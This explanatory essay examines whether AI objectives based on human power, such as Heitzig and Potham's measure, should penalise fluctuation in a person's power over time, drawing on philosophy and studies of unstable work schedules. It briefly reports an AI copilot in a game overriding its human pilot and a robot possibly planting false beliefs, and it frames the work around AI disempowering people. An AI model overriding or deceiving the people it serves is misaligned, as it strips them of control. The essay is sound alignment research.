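# Penalizing Fluctuation in a Person's Power over Time in AI Objectives

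## What it means for a person's power to fluctuate

Some researchers propose that an AI system should work to preserve or increase what people are able to do, instead of pursuing a task reward or a guess at what people want. Power here means a person's capability to attain a wide range of possible goals, whichever of them the person turns out to have. It can be measured in bits. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of 2 goals they choose has 1 bit of power, with 4 goals they have 2 bits, and with 8 goals they have 3 bits. Suppose Nadia has 2 bits in every period, while Omar alternates forever between 1 bit in one period and 3 bits in the next. Both average 2 bits. Which pattern should an AI system prefer to bring about?

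An instruction to increase people's power doesn't determine whether Nadia's course or Omar's is better, since both contain the same total power. An AI objective (the quantity that the system tries to make large) does rank them. Any formula that combines power over periods into one number puts Nadia's course above Omar's, below it or level with it, even if its author never thought about steadiness.

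### Why build an objective from human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, developed one such objective and gave two reasons for wanting it. First, an AI system that optimizes a badly specified reward, or that gathers power as a means to some other end, may disempower people, suddenly or gradually. Second, they hold that the ability to pursue diverse goals is essential to wellbeing, so protecting it would be worthwhile even if AI posed no such danger.

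Heitzig and Potham's AI system, which they call the robot, does not estimate anybody's actual goals. They doubt that the more familiar plan of learning what each person wants and then helping can work, because human goals change and behaviour is not enough to identify them. The robot needs a model of how people would act *if* they had a given goal, and a model of how the world responds. In their learning experiment, a simulated person in a small grid of cells stood behind a locked door, and the robot had no information about which cell the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This is a proof of concept with one person and one door, and the experiment included no choice between steady and fluctuating power.

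### Measuring one person's power

The measure has two steps, which Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive from a list of conditions. A goal, for them, is a set of states of the world that the person would like to see. For each possible goal they compute a goal-attainment capability, C, between 0 and 1. If the world already satisfies the goal, C is 1. If the world has reached an end state without satisfying it, C is 0. In every other state,

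C (now) = γ_h × expected C (next period),

where γ_h (gamma, with h for human) is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of whatever takes another period to arrive. C therefore comes out as the probability that the person attains the goal, marked down for the wait. Suppose γ_h is 0.9 and Nadia would like to be at the coast, three periods away. If she is certain to arrive, C is 0.9³, about 0.73. If the last train runs only half the time and she has no other way to get there, C is about 0.36. The probability is the one she would really have, given her own mistakes, other people's likely behaviour and the robot's. The conditions on C leave some freedom in the exact function, and Heitzig and Potham admit that they simply took the simplest one that fits.

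The other step combines all the goals into one number, the person's individual power I:

I = log₂ (sum over all possible goals of C^ζ).

The sum inside the logarithm is an effective number of goals, or number of options for short, and it need not be a whole number. If Nadia can attain any of four goals for sure, she has 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 options, or 2 bits. The exponent ζ (zeta), which must exceed 1, expresses a preference for reliability. Suppose she can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes. She can then give any one of the four outcomes a probability of one half. With ζ = 1, this would count as 4 × ½ = 2 options, the same as a sure choice between two goals. With ζ = 2, it counts as 4 × ¼ = 1 option, or 0 bits.

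Heitzig and Potham use a logarithm because they want a person's power in unrelated situations to add up. Someone who can pick among 4 meals and, separately, among 2 routes home has 8 combinations to choose from. The logarithm turns this multiplication into addition, so 2 bits plus 1 bit make 3.

The argument for setting ζ at exactly 2 is weaker. In a world with four possible outcomes, a person who controls which one occurs has 2 bits of power, and a person who gets the same outcome whatever she does has 0 bits. If a lottery picks among the four whatever she does, her power is log₂ (4 × (¼)^ζ), which equals −2 bits, the exact negative of full control, only when ζ = 2. This symmetry makes 2 a tidy default for ζ but gives little further support for it, because the paper also requires every state of the world to satisfy at least one possible goal. That condition keeps power from falling below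 zero, which rules out the lottery case.

A person's power in this sense also doesn't always increase with the number of options they have. Heitzig and Potham model an imperfect chooser whose accuracy depends on a rationality parameter and on the number of options. With that parameter at 3 and ζ at 2, and ignoring discounting, their formula gives about 1.6 bits of power for 4 possible goals, a peak of about 2.4 bits near 19 goals, and about 1.5 bits for 100 goals. A service can therefore make a person's power rise and then fall just by adding features.

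The discount factor γ_h also affects how much an interruption lowers measured power. C already counts goals that the person will attain later, so an outage that only postpones every goal by one period multiplies every C by γ_h, which lowers power by ζ × log₂ (1/γ_h) bits. With the gridworld experiment's values, ζ = 2 and γ_h = 0.99, this is 0.03 bits per period, so an outage would have to last about 35 periods to lower power by one bit. With γ_h = 0.5, a one-period outage lowers it by 2 bits. If a goal has a fixed date, an outage can prevent it entirely. For example, if one thing Omar might want is to vote on Tuesday, an outage on Tuesday reduces C for that goal to zero, however high γ_h is. Short interruptions therefore affect the measure mainly when some possible goals cannot wait or when γ_h is low. Someone who wants an objective to penalize fluctuation should check the set of possible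 goals and γ_h before changing the penalty.

### Uneven over time, over chance and over people

The numbers 1 and 3 can describe three quite different situations.

- Omar has 1 bit in odd periods and 3 bits in even ones. Everyone knows the schedule in advance.
- A single coin toss settles whether Priya has 1 bit for ever or 3 bits for ever. Whichever way it lands, her power never moves again.
- Sam has 1 bit in every period and Tess has 3. Neither of their lives contains any change or any uncertainty.

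Only Omar's power fluctuates. Priya faces risk, and Sam and Tess have unequal power. Heitzig and Potham give each kind of unevenness its own parameter: η (eta) for time, ρ (rho) for chance and ξ (xi) for people. Actual cases mix these kinds. If a new coin toss in each period set Omar's power at 1 bit or 3, he would face risk and his power would also fluctuate. An objective that averaged over the tosses first would assign him a steady 2 bits, though he would never have 2 bits.

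The standard model in economics uses a single number to represent attitudes to risk, to income inequality across places and to income inequality over time. *Siblings, not triplets* (Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey of over 3,000 people in which these three attitudes were only weakly correlated. The survey concerned income and climate policy, and people's preferences cannot settle what an AI system ought to aim at. But the weak correlation is evidence against setting η by looking up how much people dislike gambles. *Welfare as Simple(x) Equity Equivalents* (2017) offers a more flexible framework, with a separate degree of aversion for each dimension.

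### Concave functions, discounting and the steady equivalent

A designer can make an objective favour steady power by passing each period's power through a concave function before adding up the periods. A concave function's graph bends downward, so each further unit adds less than the one before. With the square root, which is concave, Nadia's steady power of 2 scores √2, about 1.41, in every period. Omar has a power of 1 in bad periods and 3 in good ones. He scores √1 = 1 and √3, about 1.73, which average 1.37. He scores 0.32 more than Nadia in his good periods but 0.41 less in his bad ones, so his total is lower.

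The difference between 1.41 and 1.37 is hard to interpret, but the steady equivalent expresses it in bits. This is the constant level of power that the objective ranks equal to a given fluctuating or uncertain course. For Omar it is 1.37 squared, or 1.87 bits, so the objective treats his fluctuation as equivalent to losing 0.13 bits from his average of 2 in every period. A more sharply bent function increases this loss. With minus one over the number of bits, his steady equivalent drops to 1.5. Even more sharply bent functions would bring it closer to 1 bit, the level of his worst periods, but never below it. If the function is a straight line, the steady equivalent is the average, 2 bits. If the function bends upward, the steady equivalent exceeds the average and the objective rewards fluctuation.

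Heitzig and Potham make this kind of comparison when they suggest turning their objective into a constraint. The robot could take an action only if it expects the action's long-run value to be at least that of keeping aggregate human power at its present level forever.

Discounting also makes the order of periods matter, an effect that is easy to mistake for a preference about steadiness. The robot's objective has its own discount factor, γ_r, which is separate from the person's γ_h and gives each later period less weight. Suppose there are two periods, γ_r is 0.9, and bits are added without a concave function. Then 3 bits followed by 1 scores 3.9, 2 followed by 2 scores 3.8, and 1 followed by 3 scores 3.7. Each sequence totals 4 bits, so the scores differ only because of timing. Heitzig and Potham point out that η works independently of the order of good and bad periods, while γ_r governs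 the tradeoff between nearer and later ones. *Intergenerational Discounting and Inequality* (Nesje and Piacquadio, 2026) makes the same distinction in theories of justice between generations, using one function for attitudes to time and another for attitudes to inequality.

### The same average in bits and in options

Nadia and Omar have the same average power in bits, as assumed so far, but not in options. Nadia's 2 bits give her 4 options in every period. Omar has 2 options when he has 1 bit and 8 when he has 3 bits, so he averages 5. A steady course would need 5 options, or 2.32 bits, to match his average.

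The discrepancy arises because the logarithm is concave. An objective that adds up bits penalizes fluctuation in options, even though it doesn't penalize fluctuation in bits. The table gives Omar's steady equivalent under five objectives that differ only in what they average over his periods.

| What the objective averages | Omar's steady equivalent in options | The same in bits | Who ranks higher |
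|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 5 | 2.32 | Omar |
| Square root of the number of options | 4.5 | 2.17 | Omar |
| Bits | 4 | 2 | Neither |
| Square root of bits | 3.65 | 1.87 | Nadia |
| Minus one over the number of options | 3.2 | 1.68 | Nadia |

The square root of the number of options is the awkward case. It does penalize fluctuation in options, since 4.5 is less than Omar's average of 5. It still ranks Omar above Nadia, because measured in bits it rewards him for fluctuating. (For a single person, and with η, ρ and ξ all set to 1, Heitzig and Potham's own formula amounts to the last row.)

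The condition about meals and routes home doesn't settle whether bits are the right scale, because it concerns separate situations at one moment and gives no guidance on how to average one person's good and bad years. Heitzig and Potham called the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary" in 2025, on the ground that a further transformation follows it anyway when they combine people. That is fair for the final ranking, which depends only on the whole chain of functions. But "averse to fluctuation" is an incomplete description of an objective until its designer names the scale. Two designers could each truthfully claim to penalize fluctuation, one measuring power in options and the other in bits, and their systems would choose differently between Nadia and Omar.

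## Whether steady power is worth something in itself

Naming the scale defines a penalty on fluctuation but doesn't justify one. Philosophers offer two main reasons to value steadiness. To plan, people need control they can count on, and an option held insecurely seems to be worth less than the same option held securely. Although these philosophers did not have a formula for power in mind, Heitzig and Potham's formula already provides much of what they ask for without an added penalty.

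### Control that people can plan on

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *Principles of the Civil Code*, made security the principal object of law. He argued that people feel pleasure and pain by anticipation, and that expectation lets them form a "general plan of conduct" that joins the separate moments of a life into a whole. When the law upsets an expectation, people suffer what he called the "pain of disappointed expectation" in addition to whatever they lose.

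The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made a similar point in modern terms. People value being able "to fix long-term goals" and direct their lives towards them, he argued, in a passage quoted by Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars review recent work. Raz took this as a reason for officials to make particular decisions under general rules that are open and relatively stable, though laws could still change occasionally.

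Michael Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* explains why planning needs stability. People have little time to deliberate, so they settle some matters early and fill in the details later. If Nadia decides in March to finish a boat by June, she can order the timber and her brother can book a mooring. The plan is useful only if she doesn't reconsider it every week, and she has to reconsider it whenever the workshop closes without notice.

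All this gives Nadia a reason to want the workshop open when her project needs it, but no reason to want steady power for its own sake. Bentham's advice to legislators fits this reading. He wrote that a legislator who must go against people's expectations should let the new law take effect at a distant date, because people then have time to prepare and nobody's interests suffer. He was much harsher on judges who put their own will in place of the legislator's. Nobody can foresee what such a judge will do, and Bentham distrusted even the good such a judge did.

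It also matters whether planning depends on the facts or on what people believe. Herington (2019), in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, separates three meanings of "security": the actual probability that a person will enjoy some good, the person's own estimate of that probability, and a feeling of calm assurance. Stephen John had argued that risks to people's vital needs undermine their ability to make and pursue reasonable plans. Herington replies that rational planning requires only that the person's own estimate be high, so someone who wrongly believes her job is safe can still form a sensible plan.

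Forming plans does seem to depend on what people believe about their power, but carrying them out depends on the facts. An AI objective should depend on the facts too, because beliefs are often easier to change. A system rewarded for people's confidence could earn the reward by falsely reassuring them. Heitzig and Potham's measure uses real probabilities, but they concede that their robot might still give people false beliefs about each other's behaviour when correct beliefs would reduce what people can attain.

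### Holding an option securely

The political philosophers Wolff and de-Shalit made the security argument in their 2007 book *Disadvantage*, under the name "secure functionings". A functioning is something a person manages to do or be, such as being well fed or having a home. Martha Nussbaum took up the idea as "capability security", and in a later reply to her they explain that people need to be able to sustain a level of functioning over time and to be free from the worry that ongoing risk brings. If two tenants live in identical flats for ten years, but one has a landlord who could evict her at a month's notice, then on this view she has the lesser good, even though both sleep at home every night.

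Herington tests this intuition with a case about a risk that never comes about. Ava, Bao and Carol have a heart test on their thirtieth birthday. Ava learns of a defect that has a 30 percent chance of killing her in any given year. Bao has the same defect, but the laboratory mixes up the results and tells her she is healthy. Carol is healthy and knows it. All three live outwardly identical lives and die in a car accident at forty. Herington grants that anyone choosing in advance has strong reason to prefer Carol's life to Bao's, but he denies that Bao's life went worse in the end, since the defect did not kill her and she never knew about it. Ava did lose something, because she lived with the fear.

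Many readers will still feel that Bao lacked something. An AI system doesn't have to settle whether they are right, because it chooses between prospects, not finished lives. Herington and his opponents agree that a 30 percent annual risk of death makes a prospect worse. An objective that uses probabilities therefore already favors removing the defect, without any term for steadiness.

Philip Pettit's account of robust goods is more demanding. He holds that enjoying some goods requires that one would go on enjoying them if circumstances changed in certain ways. In his best-known example, freedom, a servant whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere if his mood changed. Herington distinguishes this robustness from security. Security concerns the possible futures of the world as it now is, while robustness also covers what would happen if the world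 were different in some relevant respect. He allows that certain goods may require robustness but denies that this explains the value of security. For a designer, it matters more that Pettit objects to the master's position, so his objection would stand even if the servant's power never fluctuated.

### What makes the power rise and fall

The two arguments therefore apply to different cases. A ferry that stops every winter, a storm that brings down a power line, and a manager who can withdraw someone's access may all lower a person's power by the same amount for the same length of time.

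| Cause of the rise and fall | Planning argument | Security argument |
|---|---|---|
| A known schedule, such as office hours or seasons | Applies only if a project needs a longer unbroken stretch than the schedule allows | Does not apply, since people can rely on the schedule |
| Events that nobody can foresee, such as storms and breakdowns | Applies, though notice or a reserve reduces the harm | Applies, in proportion to the probability and the worry |
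| Another's discretion, such as a manager's or an AI system's | Applies unless the other party commits to a rule | Applies on Pettit's version even if nobody ever uses the discretion |

Neither argument applies to Omar, who knows that his power alternates between 1 bit and 3, unless he wants something that takes longer than one period at 3 bits. A penalty on fluctuation would still apply to him.

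The parameter η cannot reflect these distinctions because Heitzig and Potham impose a condition they call "momentism", under which the value of a course depends only on its sequence of power levels. If the ferry, the storm and the manager produce the same sequence, the penalty is the same. The causes can affect the value only by changing the power levels, which are calculated earlier.

### Counting the same loss twice

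They often do change the levels. Suppose, for example, that Nadia has four possible goals in a workshop: two projects that take one day and two that take three unbroken days. She reliably finishes whatever the opening hours allow, γ_h is 0.9, and ζ is 2. A project she can finish k days from now has a capability C of 0.9^k. If the workshop is always open, her power is log₂ (2 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.729²), or about 1.42 bits.

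Now suppose the workshop opens on alternate days, on a schedule she knows. She can no longer do the long projects, which need three unbroken days. On open days she has log₂ (2 × 0.9²), about 0.70 bits. On closed days even a one-day project has to wait until the next day, and she has log₂ (2 × 0.81²), about 0.39 bits. Her average is 0.54 bits, which is 0.88 bits less than before, even without a penalty on fluctuation. With η set at 1, her steady equivalent is 0.536 bits against an average of 0.544, so the penalty removes 0.008 bits. About 99 percent of her loss from the interrupted schedule was therefore already in C.

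This comparison is a little unfair to alternate days, because the workshop is also open for only half the time. A cleaner test keeps the number of open days the same and changes only the pattern. Suppose that the workshop opens for three days, closes for three, and so on. (The steady equivalents use η = 1 and leave out the robot's own discounting.)

| Schedule | Nadia's power from day to day, in bits | Average | Steady equivalent |
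|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | 1.42 | 1.424 | 1.424 |
| Three days open, three closed | Between 0.51 and 1.42 | 0.987 | 0.959 |
| Open on alternate days | 0.70 and 0.39 | 0.544 | 0.536 |

Blocks of three days give her nearly twice the average power of alternate days, since she can finish a long project in each open block. The measure captures this advantage without the penalty, as one would expect from the planning argument. But her power also varies more under the blocks, so the penalty subtracts 0.027 bits from that schedule and only 0.008 from the alternating one. It therefore works slightly against the schedule that is better for planning, and a strong enough penalty could make this effect large enough to matter.

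Advance notice also raises measured power. Suppose only one of two workshops, chosen at random, is open each day, and Nadia can get to only one a day. If she learns each morning which is open, a one-day project has a C of 0.9. If she has to guess, she is right half the time, and C is about 0.82. With two such projects, her power is 0.70 bits with notice and 0.42 without. It is constant in both cases, so a penalty on fluctuation would not penalize the lack of notice.

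Heitzig and Potham prove a similar result about the robot's own conduct. If the robot can bind itself, it does at least as well by openly committing to the policy it would have followed anyway, because the person can then plan with correct beliefs about what it will do. The proof assumes a single, perfectly rational person and a robot that always takes the best action. Under these assumptions, the objective favours predictability even without a term for it.

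The overlap depends on the list of possible goals. Without the two long projects, moving from an always-open workshop to alternate days would cost Nadia only 0.15 bits instead of 0.88. (The condition that every state satisfies some goal would add 1 inside the logarithm. With all four projects, this reduces the loss to 0.58 bits and leaves the ranking of the schedules as it was.)

### What a separate penalty could still do

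The measure also accounts for part of the security argument, because the exponent ζ reduces the value of unreliable options. It leaves out three considerations, and η suits only one of them.

The first is worry, since fear of losing an option can spoil a day on which the person still has it. C includes this harm only if the fear also changes what the person manages to do. But people worry much more about the risk of losing an option than about changes on a known schedule, so a penalty on all fluctuation is a poor way to address worry. How much unstable control harms people in practice is an empirical question, which the next section takes up.

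Pettit's concern about discretion also remains. C uses the robot's predicted behaviour, so an all-powerful robot that will predictably leave people alone doesn't reduce their measured power. Adding η doesn't help, since their power is steady. Heitzig and Potham come closer to addressing the concern with a different proposal, which is to include in the robot's model of the world a small chance that it will stop working or turn against people. Arrangements that are safe only while the robot stays benevolent then lose value, even if nobody's power has ever changed.

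η does suit one consideration, which is priority for a person's worst periods. One might hold that a bit of power matters more in periods when the person has fewer bits. Heitzig and Potham's formula can make this priority very strong. For example, if η is 1, the robot doesn't discount, and a person has 1 bit in each of two periods, then no gain in one period, however large, can make up for losing the only bit in the other.

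This kind of protection is easier to defend between separate people. Sam gets nothing out of an extra bit for Tess, so her gain doesn't compensate him. Omar's good periods can compensate him for his bad ones, because he lives through both. A designer who wants strong aversion to inequality between people can therefore consistently want much less of it, or none, between one person's days. The compensation is less convincing when the low stretch does lasting damage, or when the person at the end of a very long life has little in common with the person who went through the low stretch. Lasting damage should also appear as lower power later on.

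Heitzig and Potham give little independent argument for preferring steady power. They report that their conditions allow the function applied to each period to be a straight line, to reward unevenness over time or to penalize it. They choose a function that penalizes unevenness because they want the robot to reduce it. One of their conditions appears to force that choice. It requires that adding a final period of unlimited power change nothing, and only a function that levels off can satisfy this. Under a straight line, the unlimited period would outweigh everything before it. Anyone who accepts the condition has therefore accepted a preference for steadiness. Someone who thinks that good periods make up for bad ones will reject it, and the other conditions give them no reason to reconsider.

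A more practical defence of η is that the measure of power will have gaps. Heitzig and Potham expect their metrics to miss some important aspects of power, and they worry about convenient but inaccurate goal sets. A small penalty might partly make up for a poor goal list, for example by protecting a long project that nobody wrote down. It would be a crude safeguard, since it favoured alternate days in the workshop, and fixing the list is better where the designer can.

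### Only the total, or only the long run

The simplest opposing view is that only the total matters. Omar and Nadia have equal totals in bits, so on this view they are equally well placed, and any real harm from Omar's bad periods will show up as goals he cannot attain. The workshop example supports this view more than it supports its critics. The view is weaker when deprivation is long. Forty years at 0 bits followed by forty at 4 has the same total as eighty years at 2, but few people would be indifferent between them. That intuition probably concerns the length of the bad stretch as much as its depth, though, and η takes no account of length. Discounting aside, alternating daily between 0 and 4 bits for eighty years incurs the same penalty as spending forty years at each level.

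A more radical view is that only long-run options matter. In the online forum post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell (2022) defends an AI that maximizes people's empowerment, roughly how much their actions can influence future states of the world. The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that the best way to pursue almost any final goal is to first gain knowledge, wealth, health and influence. Cannell claims that over a long enough horizon, the plan that maximizes a person's empowerment becomes nearly the same as the plan that best serves their values, so an AI could help people without knowing what they value. On this view, a temporary loss of control matters only through its effect on the distant future.

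Readers of the post objected that people gain power partly to spend it. Charlie Steiner wrote that an AI that only wants him to be powerful would oppose his using that power. Another reader pointed to a game in which an AI copilot helps a human pilot land a lunar craft. When the designers gave the pilot's empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, since landing uses up options. Cannell answered that the game was too short to count, and that over years of missions with limited fuel, the empowering plan would be to land. He also described much apparent spending as conversion, as when an expensive trip turns money into knowledge and a good story to tell friends.

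Cannell did concede the main point, however, that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people want, and he proposed learning the short-term part from people directly. He also acknowledged that human mortality limits how patient an objective on people's behalf can be. These concessions limit his argument to interruptions that only postpone things, and leave it little force when a goal has a fixed date, such as a harvest. Heitzig and Potham's measure already separates these two cases without η.

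### Rising courses and chosen drops

David Velleman's 1991 essay *Well-Being and Time* challenges the assumption that a steady course is ideal. He argued that two lives with the same total of good moments can differ in value, and that a life that improves can be better than one that declines, because later events change the meaning of earlier ones. A hard period is not simply a loss if it taught someone something or led to a success.

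An objective with η above zero and a discount factor below 1 gets this ordering backwards. With η = 1, γ_r = 0.9 and two periods, a steady 2 bits has a steady equivalent of 2, a fall from 3 bits to 1 has a steady equivalent of 1.72, and a rise from 1 bit to 3 has a steady equivalent of 1.63. The rise, which Velleman might rank first, ranks last. Changing η does not fix this, because Heitzig and Potham require that moving power to an earlier period always increase the value.

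Velleman's claim, however, is about how well a life goes, which depends on how its events relate as a story. A measure of capability leaves out those relations. Someone who inherits influence and someone who works for it may go through the same sequence of power levels. So the essay gives a designer no particular reason to reward rising power, and doing so could even lead a system to keep people weak at first. The essay does give a reason not to treat every departure from steady power as a defect. Children become more capable as they grow, and students accept fewer options for some years to have more later.

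The hardest objection to valuing steady power in itself is that people sometimes choose to give up control for a while. One reply to Cannell mentions tourists on a deep-sea submarine trip and environmentalists who let others tie them to a tree in protest. People also do this when they go under anaesthetic or join a silent retreat. Choosing to have less power for a time is itself a use of power, and a system that smoothed out the drop would take some of that power from them.

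Heitzig and Potham's measure is partly right about this. If Nadia might want to be on the submarine, her power while she is on the quay includes her ability to get there. Her power drops once the hatch closes, and momentism rules out any allowance for her having chosen this, so the penalty is the same as if someone had locked her in.

Wolff, writing alone about disability policy, argues that a good society offers its citizens "genuine opportunities for secure functionings". This formulation avoids the problem because people can decline an opportunity. Applied to power, it would mean protecting a person's ability to have steady control while leaving them free to trade it for something else. Such an objective would have to depend on whether the person could have avoided a drop in power, which can't be determined from the sequence of power levels alone. Testing is needed to find out how an agent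 with an ordinary penalty would treat a person's choice to give up steady control.

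## What studies of people with unstable control have found

The ideal experiment would give some people steady power and others fluctuating power with the same average, and compare how they fare. The closest studies look at working hours, rank in small groups, and people's sense of control. In most of them, other things change along with the fluctuation. For example, people with unstable hours often have fewer options overall, little notice of their schedules, and a boss who sets their hours. Any of these could cause the harm even if steadiness itself didn't matter.

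### What job applicants would give up for a fixed schedule

*Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (Mas and Pallais, 2017) reports a hiring experiment that separates some of these factors. Mas and Pallais advertised telephone interviewing jobs in 68 American metropolitan areas and asked about 7,000 applicants to choose between two job descriptions. One was always a 40-hour job, Monday to Friday, nine to five, and the other had a different schedule or place of work. They varied the pay gap at random, up to $5 an hour, so the choices show how much pay people would give up for one arrangement over another. To check whether applicants were reading, they sometimes ended one description by saying that the position was unavailable. In those cases 13 percent of applicants picked it anyway, which suggests that about a quarter were choosing at random. The estimates correct for this.

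A group of 640 job applicants chose between an ordinary job and one whose hours changed from week to week. The employer would set those hours one week ahead, and they could fall on evenings and weekends but not at night. The average applicant would give up 20 percent of pay, or $3.41 an hour, to avoid the job with changing hours. Almost 40 percent would have refused it even if it paid 25 percent more than the ordinary one.

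Mas and Pallais then offered another 626 applicants a job whose hours could also fall on evenings and weekends, but which the employer would set before the job began and keep the same every week. These applicants wanted just as much extra pay, so the earlier result is weaker evidence that people value steadiness than it seems on its own.

| Alternative to Monday to Friday, nine to five | Hourly pay the average applicant would forgo to avoid it |
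|---|---|
| Hours change weekly, with one week's notice | $3.41 |
| Irregular hours, the same every week | $3.42 |
| Thursday to Monday, nine to five | $3.27 |
| Monday to Friday, noon to eight | $2.39 |
| Monday to Friday, seven to three | −$1.09 (applicants preferred it) |

Mas and Pallais conclude that people dislike working evenings and weekends but don't much mind their schedules changing from week to week. This agrees with the workshop example, where most of Nadia's loss came from projects she could no longer do. Evenings and weekends are when friends and children are free, so a measure of power that includes the goal of spending time with them would count the loss without any penalty on fluctuation.

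The steady job also involved a gamble, which complicates the comparison. Applicants would learn their hours only after accepting, and would then keep them. That resembles Priya's single coin toss, while the changing job resembles a new toss every week. Someone who disliked both risk and fluctuation could want the same premium for each job, because a bad draw would last in the steady job but end after a week in the changing one. The equal premiums might therefore reflect a dislike of risk and a dislike of fluctuation that cancel each other out.

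Applicants also differed in ways the averages don't show. The quarter who minded least would still have given up about 10 percent of pay to avoid changing hours, but essentially nothing to avoid irregular hours that stayed the same. Perhaps these people valued consistency, while others disliked the thought of being stuck working every weekend. The $3.42 figure also has a standard error of 50 cents, so the experiment could easily have missed a premium for consistency worth a few percent of pay.

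A nationally representative survey supports the first result. Mas and Pallais put a similar choice to employed and unemployed people in the Understanding America Study, an internet panel, and the average respondent would give up 29.3 percent of pay to avoid hours that the employer changed weekly. The figure for people who already had such a job was 26.9 percent, within sampling error of the figure for everyone else, so experience doesn't seem to change people's tolerance of these schedules much. But the survey did not include the irregular schedule that stays the same, so the only evidence that people mind the hours more than the change comes from the job applicants.

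There is a more general reason not to infer the value of power from such choices. Willingness to pay reflects the goals people expect to have, while Heitzig and Potham's measure counts the goals they might have. Mas and Pallais also offered a job in which people could set their own hours. Because people could still choose to work nine to five, it included every option of the ordinary job and many more, so it would score well above the ordinary job on any count of options. Yet the average applicant would have given up only 2.8 percent of pay for it. Most people apparently knew which hours they wanted and didn't care about the rest, though a quarter of survey respondents who already set their own hours would have given up 16 percent of pay to keep doing so.

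### Sleep, distress and health

Employees with unstable schedules seem to fare worse. In *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing*, Schneider and Harknett (2019) studied service workers whose employers use on-call and last-minute shifts to match staffing to customer demand. The study covered 27,792 hourly workers, according to a list of sources on soon.works. In a later summary, *Precarious Work Schedules And Population Health* (2020), they argue that unstable schedules make household finances less secure and put work in conflict with the rest of life, which in turn worsens sleep and increases psychological distress.

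Sleep is the most closely studied outcome. In *Losing sleep over work scheduling?*, Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe (2020) surveyed more than 16,000 hourly workers in shops and restaurants. They found that workers with unstable and unpredictable schedules slept less well, had more difficulty falling asleep, woke more during the night and got up tired more often.

These findings matter for policy, but they provide little evidence about fluctuation itself because of how researchers in this field measure instability. For example, *Parents’ precarious work schedules and children’s asthma management* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 4 that adds one point for each of four experiences in the past month: an on-call shift, a cancelled shift, a shift that the employer moved, and a closing shift followed within ten hours by an opening one. A worker who alternates between 20-hour and 60-hour weeks on a rota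 published a year ahead can score 0, while a worker whose hours barely vary scores 1 after a single cancellation. The scale therefore measures short notice and the employer's control. The financial channel that Harknett and Schneider describe also involves a lower average level of power, since a household short of money has fewer options every week.

Scheduling laws could help researchers separate these causes, because a rule about advance notice of shifts changes one feature of a job and leaves much of the rest unchanged. By February 2020, six American cities and one state had passed laws on unstable scheduling, but Harknett and Schneider thought it was too early to tell how much the laws improved schedules or health.

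*Unstable hours, unequal health* (Lu and Liao, 2026) is the large study that comes closest to examining fluctuation at a fixed average. It uses the Current Population Survey, a US government survey that interviews the same people for four months in a row and then, after an eight-month gap, for another four. For 55,062 people in work, Lu and Liao calculated how sharply usual weekly hours changed from month to month, then compared how people rated their own health at the start and a year later. The model also accounts for how many hours people work, so it can be used to compare four months at a steady 40 hours a week with four months at 20, 60, 60 and 20, which also average 40.

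The predicted chance of a decline in health was about 28 percent for men with perfectly steady hours and about 38 percent for men with highly volatile hours. In their abstract, Lu and Liao give the higher figure for a course of 20, 60, 60 and 20 hours, but in their results section it applies to a level of volatility equivalent to 10, 70, 70 and 10. Their coefficients imply roughly 35 percent for the milder course, which supports the results section. Among women who stayed in work, volatile hours had no clear association with declining health. When Lu and Liao included people who had reduced, suspended or left work for health reasons, women's chance of doing so was 2.5 percent with steady hours and 5.2 percent with the course of 20, 60, 60 and 20.

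The men's result also depends on how much they work. In the model, one more unit of volatility changes the log of the ratio between the chances of worse and unchanged health by −0.772 + 0.027 × weekly hours. At 40 hours this is about 0.31, so the ratio grows by roughly a third. At 29 hours it is close to zero, and below that it turns negative. If volatility were harmful by itself, men who work short hours should suffer from it too. The pattern looks more like harm from very long weeks that easy weeks don't undo. A concave function expresses this kind of asymmetry, but the asymmetry seems to appear only when the bad periods are bad enough.

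Working hours are also an awkward proxy for power. A month of 60-hour weeks leaves a person with less time and more money, so it is unclear whether to count it as a good period or a bad one. The data also don't show whether a manager cut someone's hours or she asked for a quiet month. Lu and Liao report associations and make no causal claim.

Unlike η, their index also depends on the order of the months. All three courses below contain the same hours.

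| Weekly hours in months 1 to 4 | Lu and Liao's volatility index |
|---|---|
| 20, 20, 60, 60 | 0.58 |
| 20, 60, 60, 20 | 1.00 |
| 20, 60, 20, 60 | 1.15 |

Apart from discounting, a penalty set by η would treat all three the same. If frequent change is what wears people down, η is the wrong parameter for preventing it.

### Rank that might change

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Unstable power threatens the powerful and challenges the powerless*, Scheepers, Röell and Ellemers (2015) told 80 students at Leiden University that they would design and furnish a house on a computer with a partner. The partner did not exist. They randomly made each student either the "chief designer", who would give the orders and evaluate the other's work, or the "assistant". They told some students that the roles would last for both rounds of the task, and others that the roles might change after the first.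 Every student then gave a short speech to a webcam while sensors recorded heart activity and blood pressure.

The experimenters looked for two bodily patterns. In "challenge", the heart pumps more blood and the vessels relax, which psychologists regard as a healthy response to a demanding task. In "threat", the vessels tighten and the heart's output stays low. Chief designers who might lose their role tended to show threat, and assistants who might gain it tended to show challenge. Assistants with no prospect of change showed signs of having disengaged from the task. The groups were small. The experimenters discarded eight students' data and had incomplete blood pressure readings for 15, which left roughly 14 people per condition on that measure.

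In *Hierarchy stability moderates the effect of status on stress and performance*, Knight and Mehta (2016) made 118 men and women either managers or builders. They told them either that their position was fixed or that it could change depending on how they did in a mock job interview before evaluators. They measured cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress, in saliva samples. When positions were fixed, managers had a milder cortisol response than builders. When positions could change, managers had the stronger response, and their high status no longer improved their performance in the interview.

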